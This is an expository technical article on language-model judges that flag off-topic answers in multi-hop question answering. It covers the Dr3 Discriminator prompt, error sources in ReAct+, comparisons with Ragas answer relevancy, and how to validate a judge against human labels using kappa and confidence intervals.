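# Using a language model to flag off-topic or incorrect answers in multi-hop question answering

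## Multi-hop questions and the kinds of wrong answer

Multi-hop question answering means answering questions that require combining facts from two or more sources. One example is "In which year was David Beckham's wife born?" One source names his wife, Victoria Beckham, and another gives her year of birth, 1974. Language models with access to a search engine can answer many such questions, but their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. One remedy is to have a language model, called a judge, read the question and the proposed answer and decide whether to accept the answer.

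In *Dr3*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built the best-documented judge of this kind for multi-hop questions, the Discriminator. They had noticed that many wrong answers can be recognized without fact-checking. For example, "Barack Obama" cannot be the answer to a question that asks for a birth year. The Discriminator looks for answers like this. How much such a judge can catch depends on which kinds of wrong answer it receives, and that depends on how the question-answering system arrives at its answers.

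### How a system answers a multi-hop question

Many systems follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced. They prompted a language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions, such as a search of Wikipedia, until it issued a final "finish" action containing its answer. A handful of worked examples in the prompt taught the model the format. Gao and colleagues rearranged this loop into separate, named steps and called the result ReAct+. On the Beckham question it would run roughly as follows:

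1. Decompose. The model writes a plan: find out who Beckham's wife is, then find her year of birth.
2. Search. For the first part of the plan, the model sends a query such as "David Beckham wife" to a search tool.
3. Read. The tool returns a passage, which joins the text that the model has in front of it.
4. Conclude. The model writes down what it has learned: the wife is Victoria Beckham. It then searches, reads and concludes again for her year of birth.
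5. Compose. The model puts its conclusions together and returns "1974".

Each round of searching, reading and concluding is a sub-question. The model can add sub-questions when a search doesn't find the answer, and Gao and colleagues allowed up to seven. One example in the ReAct+ prompt asks whom the *Simpsons* character Milhouse was named after. The first search returns a passage that covers the programme and the voice actor but not the name, so the model starts another sub-question with a reworded query and finds Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. Each step builds on what the model wrote earlier, so a mistake in the plan or the first conclusion can carry through to the final answer.

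### The datasets and exact match

Researchers test these systems on datasets of questions with known answers, such as HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers wrote its roughly 113,000 questions from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and each question was meant to require both. Many questions require the reader to identify a linking fact first, called a bridge entity. For example, to find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, one first has to learn that the singer is Thom Yorke. Other questions compare two things, such as two basketball players' careers. When the team checked 100 questions by hand, 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs and 2% had no answer.

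2WikiMultiHopQA is larger and more regular. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated its 192,606 questions by filling templates with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a structured database. Because each template fixes the reasoning a question needs, the questions fall cleanly into four types.

Each question in both datasets comes with a reference answer, which the dataset treats as correct. The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if its text equals the reference answer after the scoring script removes trivial differences such as capital letters and punctuation. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct attempts that exact match had scored as failures and found that in 29% of them the model had given the right answer in different words. They also found that some reference answers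 were out of date. Similarly, ReAct+ scored 31.0% on HotpotQA by exact match and 36.6% by a looser measure that accepts any answer containing the reference answer. Some of the answers counted as incorrect below are therefore probably correct but worded differently from the reference answer.

### Correct, on-topic but wrong, and off-topic

Gao and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with answers from their own system. When asked whether Danny Green or James Worthy is older, the system correctly answered "James Worthy".

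Another question asked for the birth year of the artist behind a pop love song called "Tunak". The system answered 1967, but the reference answer is 1997. The system's answer is on-topic because it gives a year, but it is wrong according to the dataset. Daler Mehndi, the Indian singer who released the hit "Tunak Tunak Tun" in 1998, was born in 1967, so the system may have answered about a song with a similar name, or the reference answer may itself be mistaken. Both years are plausible for a pop singer's birth, so only a source could settle which is correct.

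An off-topic answer is one that could not answer the question even in principle, so it is always incorrect. For example, when asked what languages Sacagawea's son spoke, the system answered "Edinburgh". The reference answer is "French and English", but even a reader who has never heard of Sacagawea can tell without a source that "Edinburgh" is wrong, because it is a city.

The most common sign of an off-topic answer is that it is the wrong kind of thing, but an answer of the right kind can also be off-topic. When asked which of two films, *The Secret Life of Pets 2* or *Love Me Deadly*, came out more recently, the system answered "Lover 3". That could pass for a film title, but it is off-topic because it is neither of the two films in the question. The Discriminator's prompt is based on this idea that a question has a range of possible answers.

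### How common off-topic answers were

Gao and colleagues measured the problem by hand-labelling the off-topic answers in five samples of 100 questions, varying the dataset, model and prompt between samples. They used text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022.

| Dataset | Model | Method and number of worked examples | Incorrect answers | Off-topic answers | Off-topic share of incorrect |
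|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | text-davinci-002 | ReAct, 6 | 68 | 27 | 40% |
| HotpotQA | text-davinci-002 | ReAct+, 6 | 66 | 29 | 44% |
| HotpotQA | text-davinci-003 | ReAct+, 6 | 61 | 22 | 36% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | text-davinci-002 | ReAct+, 6 | 64 | 21 | 33% |
| HotpotQA | text-davinci-002 | ReAct+, 4 | 76 | 33 | 43% |

Gao and colleagues put the off-topic share at approximately one third of incorrect answers. That is a little low for the pooled samples, where 132 of 335 incorrect answers (39%) were off-topic, but it fits their larger sample better. They found 112 off-topic answers among 500 HotpotQA questions, and if ReAct+ got about 69% of those questions wrong, as its exact-match score implies, the share is 32%. The differences between the rows of the table are weak evidence, because with only 60 to 76 incorrect answers in each sample, a gap of eight points between two models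 can easily arise by chance.

### Where they came from

For the 112 off-topic answers, Gao and colleagues read the whole record of each attempt and found the step where it went wrong. They traced 31% to the decomposition, 62% to the sub-questions and 7% to the final composition.

In a decomposition error, the model misreads the question or loses a keyword while planning. One question was which general manager, a member of both the College and Pro Football Halls of Fame, Philip Savage had worked under at the Baltimore Ravens. The model planned to identify the manager and then check whether he was in both Halls of Fame. It followed this plan correctly, identifying Ozzie Newsome and confirming both inductions, but it answered "Yes" instead of giving his name.

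Most errors in sub-questions were search failures. In 41% of all off-topic cases, the search tool did not return the passage the model needed, or the passage was not in the collection. Another 13% were reasoning errors, in which the model misread a passage or picked the wrong candidate from it, and 8% were errors in planning the next step. Such errors can be small. For example, when trying to find the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics, the model settled on a name, looked the man up, and recorded "From Los Angeles, California" as his nationality, so its final answer was a place instead of a nationality.

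Few errors arise in the composition step because the model has usually gone wrong before then. In the remaining 7%, the model had what it needed but left out a key part of the question or of its own conclusions when it wrote the answer.

The more sub-questions ReAct+ used, the more often its incorrect answers were off-topic. The share was 22% with one sub-question, 37% with two (the number HotpotQA questions are supposed to need), and 44% with more than two. Gao and colleagues observed that in long chains of sub-questions the model got stuck in cycles of self-correction, which filled its working text with irrelevant material until its output no longer addressed the original question. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the question at the end of each round. Hard questions may also produce both long chains and off-topic answers.

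The type of question also mattered. Gao and colleagues took 30 questions of each type from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The examples here are the ones Ho and colleagues use to define the types.

| Question type | Example | Incorrect, out of 30 | Off-topic | Off-topic share of incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Bridge-comparison | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? | 18 | 7 | 39% |
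| Compositional | Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film? | 21 | 7 | 33% |
| Inference | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? | 28 | 3 | 11% |

Bridge-comparison questions have the highest share of off-topic answers, at 7 of 18, though compositional questions are close behind at 7 of 21. To answer a bridge-comparison question, a system has to find two films' directors, compare their birth dates, and then go back from the director to the film. ReAct+ tended to leave out the last step and name the director. Gao and colleagues suggest that this happens because the chain is long, with at least four sub-questions. Plain comparison questions rarely get off-topic answers because the question includes both possible answers.

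The inference row is unusual because ReAct+ got 28 of the 30 questions wrong, yet only three of the answers were off-topic. Asked for someone's grandfather, it would find the father and stop, so its answer was wrong but still named a person. Stopping one hop early is a common error. *Back Attention* (2025) tested language models without search on 568 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", and compared how highly they ranked the right answer and two likely confusions. The right answer (Leopold) came first in 52.3% of cases and the intermediate one (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4%. On the Beckham question, the same error gives "Victoria Beckham", which is visibly off-topic because the answer should be a year, whereas on a grandfather question it gives a believable name. A reader can therefore spot the error more easily from the question and answer alone when the intermediate and final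 answers are different kinds of thing.

### How far the rates have dated

These rates all come from 2022 models, and systems have improved a great deal since. ReAct+ scored 31.0% by exact match on its HotpotQA questions. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) reports 55.0% on 5,000 HotpotQA questions from a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run locally. *WFM* (2026), which describes a retrieval system, reports accuracy of 89.6% on HotpotQA and 90.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but accuracy is not directly comparable with exact match.

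The errors have changed as well. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) annotated 1,080 answers from six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models followed exactly the right steps 94% to 100% of the time on bridge-comparison questions, where ReAct+ had gone off-topic most often. Part of that gain comes from the test, which supplied the documents and so ruled out the search failures behind 41% of the older off-topic answers. The most common fault was now extra, irrelevant hops. Models still misread questions, and one small model did so on 30% of inference questions. These categories describe the reasoning, not the final answer, so they cannot be used to calculate a current off-topic rate to compare with the older one.

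### Scoring a judge

A judge has two verdicts. It can pass an answer, which lets it stand, or flag it, which rejects it. Suppose that a system has answered ten questions, four correctly and six incorrectly, and that a judge gives these verdicts:

| Answers | Number | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| On-topic but wrong | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Off-topic | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it flags, here 2 out of 6, or 33%. Incorrect answers include both off-topic answers and on-topic answers that are wrong. Neither figure means much alone, because a judge that passed every answer would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

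These definitions treat "correct" as the positive class, so sensitivity is the rate at which the judge detects correct answers. Readers who think of the judge as a detector of bad answers may expect the opposite convention, which would swap the sensitivity and specificity figures. Gao and colleagues use both conventions. They treat "off-topic" as the positive class when reporting how well the Discriminator detects off-topic answers, but "correct" when reporting how its verdicts match correctness. With "correct" as the positive class, the Discriminator's sensitivity was 97.4% and its specificity was 33.2%.

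## The prompt that checks whether an answer fits the question

The Discriminator is a single short prompt. Gao and colleagues used text-davinci-002 both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. When judging, the model received only the question and the proposed answer, not the plan, searches, passages or intermediate conclusions. It was not given the reference answer either, so the Discriminator is a reference-free judge.

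One plausible reason a model could catch its own mistakes is that it has less to read as a judge than it had when it made them. If long chains of sub-questions make the model lose track of the original question, a fresh prompt that contains little else should help. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing the Discriminator with a judge that read the whole record.

### The instructions

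In paraphrase, the prompt runs as follows:

1. You will receive a question and an answer.
2. Work out what the possible answer to the question is.
3. Check whether the answer you received is that possible answer.
4. Write your analysis first, under the label THOUGHT. Then write YES or NO under the label JUDGMENT.

YES passes the answer and NO flags it. Worked examples come after the instructions, and the paper prints one of them. The question is "When was the Man Falls in Love born on?" and the answer is "July 5, 1984". According to the sample THOUGHT, the answer could be a year, a date or a time range, and "July 5, 1984" is a date, so the JUDGMENT is YES.

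The question in this example is garbled. "Man Falls in Love" looks like the title of a film or song, and the question has probably lost the words that pointed to a person connected with it. This hardly matters for the Discriminator, because a reader can tell that the answer should be a date without knowing whose birth the question is about. The sample THOUGHT doesn't address whether 5 July 1984 is the right date. Its reasoning would allow a bare year as readily as a full date, which helps avoid rejecting correct answers that are more or less specific than expected.

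The order of THOUGHT and JUDGMENT matters because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. When the model lists the possible answers first, it can use them to reach its verdict. If the verdict came first, the analysis could only justify a decision the model had already made.

### Four answers worked by hand

The table below applies the instructions to four answers. The first three come from Gao and colleagues' examples. The last is invented to illustrate an error they observed, in which ReAct+ names a director when the question asks for a film. The entries were worked out by hand, not generated by text-davinci-002.

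| Question | Answer | Possible answers | JUDGMENT | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is older, Danny Green or James Worthy? | James Worthy | Danny Green or James Worthy | YES | Yes |
| In which year was the artist behind "Tunak" born? | 1967 | A year | YES | No (reference answer: 1997) |
| What languages did Sacagawea's son speak? | Edinburgh | One or more languages | NO | No |
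| Which movie has the director born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*? | Christopher Nolan | *La La Land* or *Tenet* | NO | No |

"James Worthy" passes because it is one of the two names in the question. "Danny Green" would pass for the same reason, although it is the wrong answer.

The answer 1967 has to pass because the judge checks only the kind of answer. The question calls for a year, and both 1967 and the reference answer, 1997, are years, so the judge could not flag 1967 without also flagging 1997.

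"Edinburgh" fails the check, and so does "Christopher Nolan", even though most of the reasoning behind the second answer is right. Nolan directed *Tenet* and was born before Damien Chazelle, who directed *La La Land*, so a human reader could work out the correct film from the answer. The judge should still flag it because the question asks for a film.

Some of the possible answers in the table name a kind of thing, such as a year, and others are a list, such as two film titles. The prompt lets the model choose which form to use, and the choice can change the verdict. For example, ReAct+ answered "Lover 3" when asked to choose between *The Secret Life of Pets 2* and *Love Me Deadly*. That answer fails if the model lists the two films, but it may pass if the model writes only that the answer should be a film.

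### The ambiguity of "possible answer"

In their description of the method, Gao and colleagues write that the model should think of candidate answers and check whether the given answer falls within their range. The prompt is less clear because it refers to "the possible answer", in the singular. A model could read this in at least two ways, as any answer of the right kind or as the answer it thinks is likely to be true.

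On the second reading, the model answers the question from memory and compares its answer with the one it was given. This would catch some on-topic but wrong answers, but it would also flag correct answers whenever the model's memory was wrong or disagreed with the dataset. With the "Tunak" question, a model that recalled Daler Mehndi, who was born in 1967, would accept 1967 and flag the reference answer, 1997.

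The analysis in the printed example is entirely about kinds of answer, which steers the model towards the first reading. The Discriminator's verdicts also matched human labels of off-topic answers 92.77% of the time, so it probably didn't often drift into judging whether answers were true.

Later prompts also have trouble separating relevance from correctness. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* describes a relevance judge from TruLens, an open-source evaluation library, that scores answers from 0 to 3. According to the post, relevance does not include correctness, so an incorrect answer can still get a perfect score. However, the prompt also instructs the model to give 0 to any response that is "confidently FALSE", which requires the model to judge whether the response is true.

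Snowflake's test results suggest that GPT-4o checked more than whether an answer was the right kind of thing. The test used HotpotQA questions, with half of the answers being reference answers and the other half shuffled from other questions. GPT-4o's precision was 99.24% and its recall 65.5%, which implies that it accepted only about 0.5% of the shuffled answers. Some shuffled answers must have been the right kind of thing by chance, such as one actor's name in place of another's, and a model that checked only the kind of answer would have accepted those. GPT-4o probably used information from its training about the people and places involved.

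The same judge rejected about a third of the reference answers, while the Discriminator flagged 2.6% of correct ones. This may be partly because the judge was judging truth, but its prompt also tells it to favor responses that give relevant context for every part of the question, which a bare name or date can't do.

A clearer prompt would ask the model what kind of thing could answer the question and tell it to ignore whether the answer is true. The prompt in *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from the monitoring software company Langfuse, tells the model to ignore factual correctness, as well as style and length. It also tells the model to fail refusals and answers that address a related but different question or only part of the question. But it doesn't ask the model to work out the possible answers, and its output format makes the model commit to a verdict before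 writing any reasoning.

### Earlier checks on answers

Question-answering systems checked the kind of an answer long before language models. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, they commonly began by predicting the expected answer type, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when", and then looked for text of that type in the passages they had retrieved. Li and Roth (2002), in *Learning Question Classifiers*, trained a program to sort questions into six broad classes, including human, location and number, and 50 finer ones. If a system used the predicted type as a strict filter, a wrong prediction could exclude the correct answer.

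IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, reversed this order. As Murdock and colleagues (2012) explain in *Typing Candidate Answers Using Type Coercion*, Watson first generated candidate answers and then estimated how well each one fitted the type named in the clue, such as "this president" or "this river". It drew on several sources to judge this fit and treated the result as one piece of evidence among many, so a poor match did not automatically rule a candidate out. The Discriminator also checks the type after the system has produced an answer, but it outputs only yes or no.

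The Answer Validation Exercise, which ran from 2006 to 2008 as part of the European evaluation campaign CLEF, gave systems the harder task of deciding whether an answer was correct and whether a supporting text justified it. In the first year, the organizers turned each question and answer into a statement, such as "David Beckham's wife was born in 1974", and systems judged whether the text implied it. Because systems had the text, they could in principle reject a false year as well as an answer of the wrong kind.

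Gao and colleagues compare off-topic answers to off-topic essays and spoken responses in language tests. Louis and Higgins (2010), in *Off-topic Essay Detection Using Short Prompt Texts*, detected such essays by comparing their vocabulary with the prompt's. This works less well for short factual answers, which are often on the right subject but of the wrong type. For example, "Christopher Nolan" is closely related to a question about *Tenet*, but it is the wrong type of answer if the question asks for a film.

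### Ragas: from the answer back to a question

Ragas, a widely used set of measures for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation, replaces the direct question with a comparison. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. Es, James and colleagues (2023) define an answer as relevant if it addresses the question directly and appropriately. Like Gao and colleagues, they leave factual accuracy out of the definition, but unlike them, they penalize answers that are incomplete or contain redundant information.

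The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads the answer, without the original question, and writes several questions that it could be answering.
2. A second model converts the original question and each generated question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.
3. The program measures how similar each generated question is to the original and takes the average.

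The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If q is the original question and q₁ to qₙ are the generated ones, the score is:

AR = [sim(q, q₁) + sim(q, q₂) + … + sim(q, qₙ)] / n

This check is based on the idea that a reader can reconstruct the question from a good answer. The *Response Relevancy* page of the Ragas documentation illustrates this with the question "Where is France and what is its capital?" From the incomplete answer "France is in western Europe", a model might generate "In which part of Europe is France located?" That question doesn't mention a capital, so it is less similar to the original than a question generated from a complete answer would be.

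In another example from Ragas, the answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.917 for the question "When was the first super bowl?" The answer repeats most of the question, so the question is easy to reconstruct. If the year were 1977 instead, a model would probably generate the same questions and the score would be about as high. Like the Discriminator, the method is therefore likely to pass answers that are on-topic but wrong.

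### A one-word answer

Multi-hop systems such as ReAct+ usually return a bare name or date, which gives the model far less information for generating a question. The table below shows questions that a model might generate from five answers to "In which year was David Beckham's wife born?" The similarities are rough expectations, not computed scores.

| Answer | Type of answer | Question a model might generate | Likely similarity to the original |
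|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Correct | In which year did Richard Nixon resign? | Low |
| 1975 | On-topic but wrong | In which year did the Vietnam War end? | Low |
| Victoria Beckham | Off-topic | Who is David Beckham's wife? | High |
| David Beckham's wife was born in 1974. | Correct | When was David Beckham's wife born? | High |
| David Beckham's wife was born in 1975. | On-topic but wrong | When was David Beckham's wife born? | High |

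Many questions have the answer "1974", and nothing in that answer points the model to the one about Beckham's wife. The off-topic answer "Victoria Beckham" is much more closely tied to the original question, so it is likely to score higher than "1974", the correct answer. The Discriminator would judge both answers correctly, because it processes the question and the answer together.

Rewriting each short answer as a full sentence before scoring it would not solve the problem, because the added words would have to come from the question and would make even a bad answer look relevant. For example, "Edinburgh" would become "Sacagawea's son spoke Edinburgh", from which a model could easily generate a question about the languages he spoke.

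Es and colleagues tested the method on longer answers. They had ChatGPT write questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and answer each one twice, once normally and once in a deliberately incomplete way. The method's scores agreed with human annotators about which answer was better 78% of the time. Asking ChatGPT to score each answer directly gave 52% agreement, and asking it to choose between them gave 40%, while guessing would give about 50%. These results favour the indirect method over the direct prompts used in 2023 for detecting incomplete answers, but they don't show whether it can detect an answer of the wrong kind.

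Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, tested Ragas and two other judges on HotpotQA, whose answers are short. They simulated nine question-answering systems by mixing reference answers with answers taken from elsewhere in Wikipedia, so that between 70% and 90% of each system's answers were good. Ragas classified 76.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 71.6% for a GPT-3.5 judge given a direct prompt and worked examples, and 81.3% for the paper's own trained classifier. About 80% of the answers were good on average, so a judge that passed every answer would have scored about 80%, higher than both Ragas and the GPT-3.5 judge.

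This result is consistent with the Beckham example, but it doesn't show that short answers were the cause. Ragas did only slightly better, at 77.8%, on a dataset of paragraph-length chat responses.

### What later versions do

Later versions of Ragas keep the same basic method and generate three questions by default. They also have the model judge whether the answer is noncommittal. A copy of the later prompt in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* defines this as evasive, vague or ambiguous, and gives "I don't know" as an example. In AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which reproduces the Ragas method, the score becomes 0 if the model marks the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. This deals with refusals but not with short answers. A correct answer of "1974" is not evasive, but a model might call it ambiguous, and if it did so every time, the answer would score 0.

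Short answers may also have become harder to score because the measure no longer appears to use the retrieved passages. In an older version of Ragas' *Metrics*, the setting for this measure is "qac", which appears to stand for question, answer and context (the retrieved passages). The later version requires only the question and the response. A model that saw a passage about Victoria Beckham alongside the answer "1974" could reasonably generate "When was Victoria Beckham born?"

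The measure is still in use. The guide to moving to version 0.4 of Ragas includes it, and *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, also scores answer relevance by average cosine similarity. Langfuse points out that a direct yes-or-no judge is simpler and cheaper because it needs no embeddings, and that developers can read and edit its criteria when a verdict looks wrong. A direct judge is also given the question, which is an advantage when the answer is a single word.

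## Checking the judge against human labels

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of the same answers. Gao and colleagues did this for the Discriminator on HotpotQA, and its verdicts on whether answers were off-topic matched the human labels 92.77% of the time. The strength of this result depends on who labelled the answers, how many they labelled and what share were off-topic.

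### The procedure

A sound check has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the answers that the judge will have to deal with in use.
2. Write down what each label means, and let the annotators practise on answers outside the sample.
3. Have at least two people label every answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Measure how often they agree, then settle the disagreements, for example by asking a third person.
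5. Count how many answers fall under each combination of human label and verdict.
6. Report both kinds of error, misses and false alarms, with intervals that show how far chance could have moved them.

The sample should be random because a judge's accuracy depends on the mix of answers it receives. Snowflake's test used reference answers shuffled between questions, and those may be easier for a judge to reject than a real system's mistakes.

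The mix of answers can also change once the judge is in use. In the full Dr3 system, a second component revises each flagged answer until the Discriminator passes it or the possible revisions run out. Before any revision, the Discriminator flagged 23.69% of answers as off-topic, and human experts flagged 23.09%. After revision, the Discriminator flagged 7.42% and the experts 10.24%. Revising answers until they pass favours those the judge wrongly accepts, so checking the judge only on the original answers would have made the revised ones look better than they were.

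Annotators should label answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. A confident verdict, especially one with reasoning attached, could sway them in borderline cases and inflate the measured agreement between the judge and the annotators.

*StepGap* (2026), which describes a checker for unsupported steps in multi-hop reasoning, gives an example of steps 2 to 4. Two annotators with graduate training in language processing spent 30 minutes on 20 practice steps and discussed the borderline cases, then labelled 181 reasoning steps from 82 questions. The final rules separate similar faults. Retrieved evidence about a different entity from the claim is irrelevant. If the evidence is about the right entity but doesn't establish the claim, the step has a "missing bridge". A third, senior annotator settled disagreements.

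Annotators also need rules for off-topic answers. One annotator might call "From Los Angeles, California" off-topic for a question about nationality, while another might accept it as a loose way of saying "American". A written rule would at least make them treat such answers the same way.

### Reconstructing the Discriminator's results

Gao and colleagues report that the Discriminator had an accuracy of 92.77%, a precision of 83.76%, a recall of 85.21% and an F1 score of 84.82%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that the human labels also count as off-topic. Recall is the share of off-topic answers that the Discriminator flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

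The paper does not give the counts behind these scores, but they can be reconstructed:

1. The paper's separate table of correct and incorrect answers covers 498 answers. The experts' figure of 23.09% off-topic corresponds to 115 of them.
2. A recall of 85.21% means that the judge flagged 98 of the 115 and missed 17.
3. If those 98 hits make up 83.76% of all flags, there were 117 flags, of which 19 were false alarms.
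4. The other 364 answers were on-topic, and the judge passed them.

| Human label | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 98 | 17 | 115 |
| On-topic | 19 | 364 | 383 |
| Total | 117 | 381 | 498 |

The reported accuracy was not used in any of these steps, so it can check them. The judge agrees with the human labels on 98 + 364 = 462 of the 498 answers, or 92.77%, which matches the reported figure.

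Two small discrepancies remain, neither large enough to matter for what follows. The F1 score should be 84.48%, not 84.82%, and calculating it from the published precision and recall, without the reconstruction, gives the same result. The unrounded value is 84.4828%, so someone may have dropped a digit when copying it. The Discriminator's own off-topic rate of 23.69% corresponds to 118 flags, one more than in the table.

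Most of the 19 false alarms in this table were probably answers that were on-topic but wrong, since the Discriminator flagged only 2.6% of correct answers. In those cases, the judge rejected an incorrect answer for the wrong reason.

### What plain agreement leaves out

The Discriminator's accuracy of 92.77% is best compared with the 76.9% that a judge would score by never flagging an answer. Such a judge would agree with the human labels on all 383 on-topic answers but catch none of the off-topic ones.

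Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Its formula is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans labeled answers independently, each assigning each label at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

In the reconstructed table, the judge flags 23.5% of answers and the humans label 23.1% as off-topic. By chance, both would call an answer off-topic 0.235 × 0.231 = 5.4% of the time, and both would call it on-topic 0.765 × 0.769 = 58.8% of the time. The unrounded values add up to an expected agreement of 64.3%, so kappa is (0.928 − 0.643) / (1 − 0.643), or about 0.80. The judge that never flags has a kappa of 0 because its 76.9% agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

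Kappa can mislead when one label is very rare. For *REALHOP* (2026), a test of multi-hop reasoning, two annotators checked 50 questions for faults. One marked a single question as questionable and the other marked none, so they agreed on 49 of 50. Expected agreement was also 98%, which makes kappa 0. There were almost no faults to agree about, so the sample could not show whether the annotators would recognize the same ones. The raw counts make this clear, but a reader who saw only kappa could conclude that the labels were worthless.

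Kappa also does not distinguish misses from false alarms, so a report should give both error rates. The Discriminator missed 17 of 115 off-topic answers (14.8%) and flagged 19 of 383 on-topic ones (5.0%). A judge with 36 misses and no false alarms would have the same accuracy and a similar kappa (about 0.77), but it would let through almost a third of the off-topic answers.

### Intervals

These rates come from one sample, and another sample of the same size would give slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a proportion p measured on n answers, the Wilson interval is:

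[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the Discriminator's recall, p is 98/115. The sample size n is 115 rather than 498 because recall counts only the off-topic answers.

| Measure | Count | Value | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 462 of 498 | 92.8% | 90% to 95% |
| Recall | 98 of 115 | 85.2% | 78% to 91% |
| Precision | 98 of 117 | 83.8% | 76% to 89% |
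| False-alarm rate | 19 of 383 | 5.0% | 3% to 8% |

The true recall could therefore be from about 80% to 90%. If another judge had 89% recall on a similar sample, that would be weak evidence that it was better.

A simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives results similar to the Wilson interval for rates near 50% but fails near 0% and 100%. If a judge labels all 50 answers correctly, the simpler formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the judge can't make errors. The Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

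Both formulas account only for chance in which answers were chosen. They treat the labels as correct, so neither interval would widen if the annotators had misunderstood the task.

### How well people agree

Gao and colleagues conclude that the Discriminator is comparable to human judgment. To support this, one would compare the judge's agreement with a person to the agreement between two people. If two people labelling the same answers reached a kappa of 0.80, the judge would be about as consistent with a person as a second person is, but if they reached 0.95, it would be clearly less consistent.

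The paper does not compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. It refers to "human evaluation" and "expert" ratios but does not report how many annotators there were, how well they agreed, how they settled disagreements or whether they saw the judge's verdicts.

The labels might vary. The reconstruction contains 115 off-topic answers, while Gao and colleagues used 112 from 500 HotpotQA questions in their analysis of causes and 108 in their analysis of sub-questions. The analyses may have used different samples or different runs of the system. But if the answers were the same, the number labeled off-topic changed by up to seven, which would be large compared with the judge's 17 misses.

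The two annotators in *StepGap* reached a kappa of 0.704 on whether a reasoning step had a gap at all. Agreement on the type of gap was 0.71 for irrelevant evidence but only 0.43 for a missing bridge, even though the practice session had concentrated on the boundary between those two. Some of a judge's apparent errors will therefore be cases on which people also disagree. Gaps in reasoning are probably harder to label than off-topic answers, such as "Edinburgh" in response to a question about languages, because the annotator has to compare a claim with evidence.

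### What recent studies do

Recent papers often check their judges on smaller samples than Gao and colleagues used, and report higher agreement. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) used a judge to label answers from datasets that included HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. People then relabelled 100 of the items without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with the judge on 98%, with a kappa of 0.96. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the sample must have been fairly evenly balanced between correct and incorrect answers. A judge that gave every answer the same label would have scored not much more than 50%, so accuracy overstates the judge's performance less here than it does for the Discriminator.

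The result still doesn't show that this judge is better than the Discriminator. The judge compared each answer with the reference answer, which is usually easier than judging an answer from the question alone. Liu and colleagues also ran three versions of the judge's prompt and kept an answer only if all three verdicts agreed. That is a sensible way to build a clean dataset, but it removes the answers on which the judge was inconsistent, so the 98% applies only to the easier ones that were left.

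In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) checked a GPT-5 judge against one human annotator, who labelled 50 answers from each model for each of three kinds of question. The two agreed on 98.0% of answers to questions with a single answer and 99.3% where several answers were acceptable. For ambiguous questions, where the judge had to decide whether the model had asked for clarification, they agreed every time. With only one annotator, we can't tell how often a second person would have given the same labels.

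The sample size is also unclear. The study's five models would give 250 answers for each kind of question, but no whole number out of 250 rounds to 99.3%. That percentage does fit 149 out of 150, which would mean three models. Publishing the counts would have settled this, as it would for the Discriminator.

Another approach is to compare one judge with others. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of memory in AI agents, used Qwen3-32B as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of four other models as well as with human labels. Agreement between models is easy to measure on thousands of answers and can reveal an unreliable judge. But it can't replace human labels, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

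### Rare errors

A sample of 100 answers is enough to show that a judge is broadly reliable. Liu and colleagues' result of 98 out of 100 has a confidence interval of 93% to 99%, which rules out a judge that is wrong one time in five. But the sample is too small to distinguish a judge that is wrong once in 20 answers from one that is wrong once in 100.

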